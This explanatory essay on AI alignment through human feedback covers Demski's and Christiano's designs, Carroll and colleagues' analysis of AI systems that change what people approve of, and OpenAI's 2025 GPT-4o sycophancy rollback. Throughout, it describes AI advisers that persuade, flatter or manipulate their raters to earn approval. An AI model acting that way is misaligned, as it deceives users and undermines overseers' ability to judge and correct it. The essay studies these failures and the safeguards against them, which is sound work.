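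Demski's revised design resembles earlier ideas from Paul Christiano, lead author of the study that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano's approval-directed agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer to approve of most. Demski also wants systems to learn from approval, but he treats it as evidence that may be mistaken. If an overseer would approve most of flattering advice, an approval-directed agent would give it, but Demski's system is supposed to be able to learn that she regrets approving of it.

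In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model. To assess a business plan, for example, she might ask one copy about market size and another about competitors, then combine the answers. Developers train a new model to give similar answers faster, and the person then works with copies of that model. Demski describes this as an approximation of an ideal called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person can consult other people who each have the same kind of help, and so on.

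A person makes the final decisions at every step, and Demski thinks this plausibly helps to keep the system safe and correctable. It may also limit what the system can do, because that person has to divide every problem into parts that people can understand. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes how a model that knows more than its overseers could suggest plans that look good to them but have serious consequences they can't foresee.

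A recursive quantilizer could adopt ways of reasoning that no person would have thought of, if standards derived from human feedback approved of them. Someone in HCH can also ask her helpers how best to answer a question, but she has to think of asking, and if every helper first asked how to answer, none of them would ever answer. Demski argues that people who noticed a systematic flaw in HCH's reasoning would have no systematic way to correct it. One reader replied that the people inside HCH could correct it themselves if they had enough time and helpers.

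In amplification, a person who notices that the helpers' answers have become strange can refuse to use them. Demski's recursive quantilizer is free to improve the reasoning, but it leaves that judgement to other systems, so a lot depends on whether the first generation already has good standards. Demski thinks a criticism of amplification by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky may apply to both designs. The criticism is that the design might have to start with a system so competent and trustworthy that anyone able to build it would already have solved the problem.

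### Feedback on every part

Demski continued this work in the series *Pointing at Normativity*. In 2024 he proposed that a system should accept complete feedback, meaning its trainers can give feedback on any part of it, including its hypotheses about what their feedback means. Feedback in ordinary reinforcement learning is partial because trainers can only change the rewards.

Suppose a rater rewards good advice in 90 cases and mistakenly rewards flattery in 10. The hypothesis "she rewards good advice" mispredicts 10 cases, while "good advice is whatever she rewards" mispredicts none. A system that learns only by predicting rewards will therefore favor the second hypothesis, and more strongly as her mistakes add up. With complete feedback, she could reject that hypothesis directly. Demski argues that systems with partial feedback will always have some harmful hypotheses that no amount of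 feedback can rule out.

Demski presents complete feedback as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Trainers still have to notice the harmful hypotheses, and the system has to learn which feedback is legitimate. Demski wants it to accept the feedback it has already received while distrusting any future feedback it could get by manipulating people. He leaves open whether a system can do this without learning to ignore honest corrections that it wrongly considers illegitimate.

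Demski describes the idea in terms of logical induction, a theory in which a system's beliefs are like prices in a betting market. Many small programs, called traders, bet on which claims are true, and those that bet well gain influence. Trainers would give feedback by adding traders of their own. A critic of the proposal pointed out that if a training process constantly adjusts beliefs to fit the evidence, and trainers push some beliefs away from the evidence, the process may undo their changes. This objection is weaker when the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well, as it does with R and −R, because undoing the trainers' changes would then not improve the fit.

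In 2025 Demski used the same market to explain how a judgement can be open to correction and still count as evidence. When a trader buys, the purchase is both a prediction that the price will rise and evidence that earlier prices were too low. A rater's vote or review could work similarly. It would count for or against other people's judgements, and it would lose influence if later judgements went against it.

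Another critic objected that such a market can base its conclusions about philosophical questions only on the intuitions it started with. Proofs eventually settle bets about mathematics, but if two groups of raters with different intuitions about candour and encouragement each trained such a system, the two systems could reach different answers.

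## What if the AI changes what people approve of?

Demski wants a system to distrust feedback that it could get by manipulating people. To do that, the system needs a way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, and people's ratings may not provide one. Suppose raters would vote the same way on a business plan tomorrow as today, and another panel of reviewers would not change the result. The target is then repeatable and has converged, but a system that learns from approval can still raise its score either by writing better advice or by changing its raters' preferences to favor the advice it already writes.

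An AI can change what people approve of even when the reward model predicts their approval perfectly, whereas in overoptimisation a system exploits the reward model's mistakes. Such changes also differ from the ordinary instability of ratings, because random changes of mind partly cancel out over many raters, but training pushes steadily towards whatever earns approval.

### Two versions of one founder

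Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step, an AI system's action can change both the outside world and a person's cognitive state, θ (theta). This state covers anything that affects her ratings, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The system influences her if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

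In their main example, the system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see but would want to see if he became a conspiracy theorist. The same structure fits a founder who consults an AI adviser every week. The adviser can give her plain advice or persuade her that people who doubt her plan are just envious. She now rates a session of plain advice at 10 and a session of persuasion at −100. One session of persuasion converts her, and she then rates persuasion at 100 and plain advice at −100, though a session of plain advice would change her back.

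The table compares an adviser that always gives plain advice with one that always persuades. Each cell lists the total for plain advice, then the total for persuasion.

| Whose ratings count | One session | Two sessions | Three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder as she was at the start | 10 / −100 | 20 / −200 | 30 / −300 |
| The founder as she is when each session begins | 10 / −100 | 20 / 0 | 30 / 100 |
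| The founder as she is at the end | 10 / 100 | 20 / 200 | 30 / 300 |

Judged by her initial preferences, plain advice is always better. Judged by her final preferences, persuasion is better after a single session, because it has shaped the preferences used to judge it. Judged by her current preferences, plain advice is better over one or two sessions and persuasion is better over three. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

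### Whose ratings should count?

Carroll and colleagues argue that each of these rules resembles how some existing systems work. Recommender systems that learn from clicks follow current preferences, because people click on what they want at that moment. This rule lets later approval outweigh the founder's one-time objection, even though it sounds respectful. If she had rated the first session of persuasion at −1,000 instead of −100, persuasion would still have the higher total from the thirteenth session on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people who, once changed, never change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

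She could object more strongly if she knows how many sessions are coming, but the converted founder could raise her own ratings in response, and the two could keep escalating forever.

Standard RLHF is closer to judging by final preferences, because raters compare answers after reading them. An answer that persuades a rater is rewarded, whether it used evidence, flattery or an air of authority. Carroll and colleagues think judging by final preferences leaves even more room for manipulation, since it gives no weight to any objections people had before their preferences changed.

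Training on a reward model fitted beforehand can amount to judging by initial preferences. This protects the founder, but it would also protect a conspiracy theorist's wish to stay one. If Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist and later recovered by chance, a system that followed his initial preferences would turn him back into one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically retraining the reward model might not help, because Bob would repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

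Serving someone's initial preferences can even mean changing him against his later will. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he comes to dislike the life.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans is not a general solution either. It rules out slow campaigns of persuasion, but a system has to look further ahead to learn to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and loses trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing.

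### If she is glad of the change

Now suppose the converted founder also approves of her conversion. She says she used to be anxious and easily discouraged, and she is grateful to the adviser for curing her. This is higher-order feedback, and it seems to count for more than the fact that she likes the sessions. But before her conversion, she would have been horrified at the prospect of becoming this person, and that is higher-order feedback too. Asking whether she stands by her view of the change gives us no new information, because she would say yes both before and after it.

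The persuasion also produced her gratitude. Suppose people end up glad about 95% of the changes that improve their judgement and 90% of the changes that damage it. She is then only about 1.06 times as likely (0.95/0.90) to be glad if the change improved her judgement as if it damaged it. If a developer trained the adviser to make people glad they had changed, the 90% would probably rise, and the little evidence her answer provides would disappear.

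We can't settle the matter by relying on the earlier self's horror either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. They give her case the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob. If those intuitions are right, a rule based only on this structure must get one of the cases wrong, because it has to treat them alike.

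Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model only indirectly captures people's views about being influenced, and suggest having reward functions explicitly score a change of reward function. That would describe the founder's two attitudes more accurately, but it wouldn't determine which one should take priority.

### A chatbot that users liked too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

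OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

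Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the new version with the old one, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and released the update.

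The A/B tests and the button data both measured whether users liked the answers, so their agreement was weak evidence that the answers were good. The experts had a different standard. OpenAI describes them as people who had absorbed its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons. Yang and colleagues found that other models were nearly as sycophantic before preference training as after it, so the new signal may have strengthened an existing tendency. The case also doesn't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's standards. Users may have already liked flattery, in which case the update exploited their taste without changing it.

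After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release, and announce even small updates. These changes give more authority to reviewers who apply a standard that OpenAI wrote.

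OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this could help or hurt. Users' later ratings will count against flattery if they tire of it, as they do of clickbait, but will reward it if it works like the founder's adviser.

### How easily do people's judgements move?

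Experiments show that a system can shift people's judgements, though most of the evidence is about short-term effects. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, a mislabelled page led people to defend answers they had rejected. The way a platform scores its raters may also shift their judgements, as seems to have happened on Community Notes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) is closer to the founder's case. It found that flattering systems made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the system. People still preferred those systems, so anyone who followed their ratings would have built more of them.

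*Constructive Alignment* collects evidence from older platforms. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. With that many users, even a difference of about 0.005 standard deviations would have been statistically significant if half had seen each version, so the sample size doesn't show how much any one user changed. In another experiment, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 election in the United States followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

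None of these experiments trained a system on people's approval and then tested whether it had learned to change their standards. The founder's adviser is still a model of what could happen, but the experiments make its main assumption, that a system can influence the people who judge it, more plausible.

### Asking before exposure

A developer could ask people in advance which kinds of influence they would accept, and treat those kinds as legitimate. The founder might agree to hear evidence against her plan but refuse any attempt to change how she feels about criticism.

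Consent works best when people can understand what they are agreeing to. Diana could decide on a good day that she wants nudges on bad ones. But someone who asks a therapy chatbot for help may at first endorse the habits of thought that harm him and question them only during therapy. Developers also have to decide when to ask. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. If the first instruction takes priority because it came earlier, her opinion from the week before should count for even more. And if something had already influenced her by then, the developer would need to look further back for an Alice whom nothing had influenced, so the regress would continue into her past.

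Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test that doesn't favour the person's preferences at any one date. An AI system may act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could come to have, and among these it should choose one that no other permitted course improves on. If plain advice counts as doing nothing in the founder's case, persuasion fails the test because her present self rates it lower than plain advice. Suppose the adviser could also check her market figures without changing her standards, and that her present self rates this at 20 and her converted self at −90. Both selves prefer this to plain advice, so the test permits it.

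This rule avoids ranking the two selves, but it is very cautious. Diana's trainer could never nudge her. The rule also gives a veto to people who don't exist yet and would exist only through manipulation. If the converted founder would rate the market check at −150, the adviser couldn't offer the check, even if it didn't intend to convert her. *Constructive Alignment* objects that doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so the rule would often recommend it.

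### Reviewers from outside

Another protection is to use reviewers whom the system hasn't influenced. Suppose that after a month with a flattering adviser, 80 of 100 founders prefer its answers to blunt ones, while only 55 of 100 similar founders who never used it do. If a random draw decided who used the adviser, the 25-point difference estimates the adviser's influence on their preferences. In its A/B tests, OpenAI asked people using the new model whether they liked it, so this kind of comparison could have added useful information.

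Under this standard, a person's judgement counts if it would have been the same without the system. Carroll and colleagues examine a version that rates each action by the preferences a person would have developed on her own. This allows for natural changes of mind, but the system gets no credit for helping people improve faster than they would have unaided. It also doesn't prevent all unwanted influence, because people's natural preferences may favour that influence, as the would-be poet's do. A stricter version forbids the system to alter the natural course of someone's preferences. In most of their examples, the system can then only do nothing.

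Outside reviewers can also lose their independence while reviewing. They have to read a persuasive answer to judge it, and one reading may be enough to persuade them. They could instead read a neutral description written by someone else, but then the result depends on how that person describes the answer. Outside reviewers may also be hard to find, since about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week by the time of the GPT-4o update.

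Even ideal outsiders would answer only part of the question, because the 25-point difference shows that the adviser changed the founders' preferences but not whether it made them worse. Outsiders as tired as Diana might all reject the nudge. A developer would still need a reason to favor their view beyond the fact that the system didn't cause it, and the regress starts again with that reason.

### Judging how the change came about

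Bob and Diana's ratings have the same structure, but the ways in which they change may differ. Conspiracy theories would fill Bob's head with falsehoods, while Diana's trainer needn't tell her anything untrue. *Constructive Alignment* proposes to judge influence partly by such features of the process. It would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within these limits:

- *Inner coherence:* the system must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
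- *Reflective endorsement:* at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence:* her preferences must stay close to where they would have been under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity:* the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

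The limit on influence caps the total gap between the founder's preferences and the baseline, added up over every step. Suppose she gives candour a weight of 0.8 and would keep it there with a human adviser, while the AI adviser lowers it by 0.05 a session. After six sessions the gap is 0.30 and the total is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.05, which exceeds a limit of 1. This catches slow manipulation, but a lasting change keeps adding to the total after the system stops influencing her. If the adviser moved the weight by 0.1 once and never again, the total would still pass 1 in the eleventh session, so teaching her a lesson she never forgot would eventually break the limit too.

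A second cap limits the size of the gap at any moment, however slowly it opened, although *Constructive Alignment* describes it as a limit on speed. Both caps also compare average preferences, so an adviser equally likely to push her towards candour or away from it would be counted as having no influence.

Much depends on the baseline for judging the AI's influence. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, but notes that leaving people alone is a poor baseline where their preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. A developer who picks a human adviser as the founder's baseline has decided that such an adviser's influence is legitimate.

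Reflective endorsement depends on the views a person ends up with, so the founder passes if she has been converted and is grateful for it. She may also pass the coherence test if the adviser changed her wants, goals and values together. Honest advice could do worse on that test, because it creates a conflict between her wish for reassurance and her goal of building a company that survives.

The requirement not to spread factual errors is more promising, because someone can check facts without asking either version of the founder. The adviser told her that her critics were envious. If they were in fact experienced investors with sound objections, it broke the requirement, whatever she thinks of its method now. True information can also change preferences. In earlier work by the same team, correcting students' mistaken beliefs about education changed what they wanted from it. But an adviser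 could win the founder over by telling her true stories about companies that succeeded against the odds and leaving out the ones that failed. To condemn that, a developer needs a standard for which truths to include, and people disagree more about such standards than about facts.

*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that its limits reflect normative choices and aren't uniquely correct. If its authors choose the limits, the chain of approval ends with them. If users choose, a system that influences users could also influence that choice, for instance by persuading the founder that a generous budget for influence shows an open mind.

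The negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour have the advantage of not changing when a single user changes her mind. A duty to tell founders about fatal flaws would still apply after the founder had been converted. The Model Spec that OpenAI's experts had in mind worked somewhat like this, except that the company wrote it. Negotiation would give more people a say, but the negotiators might be using the same assistants while deciding what to ask of them.
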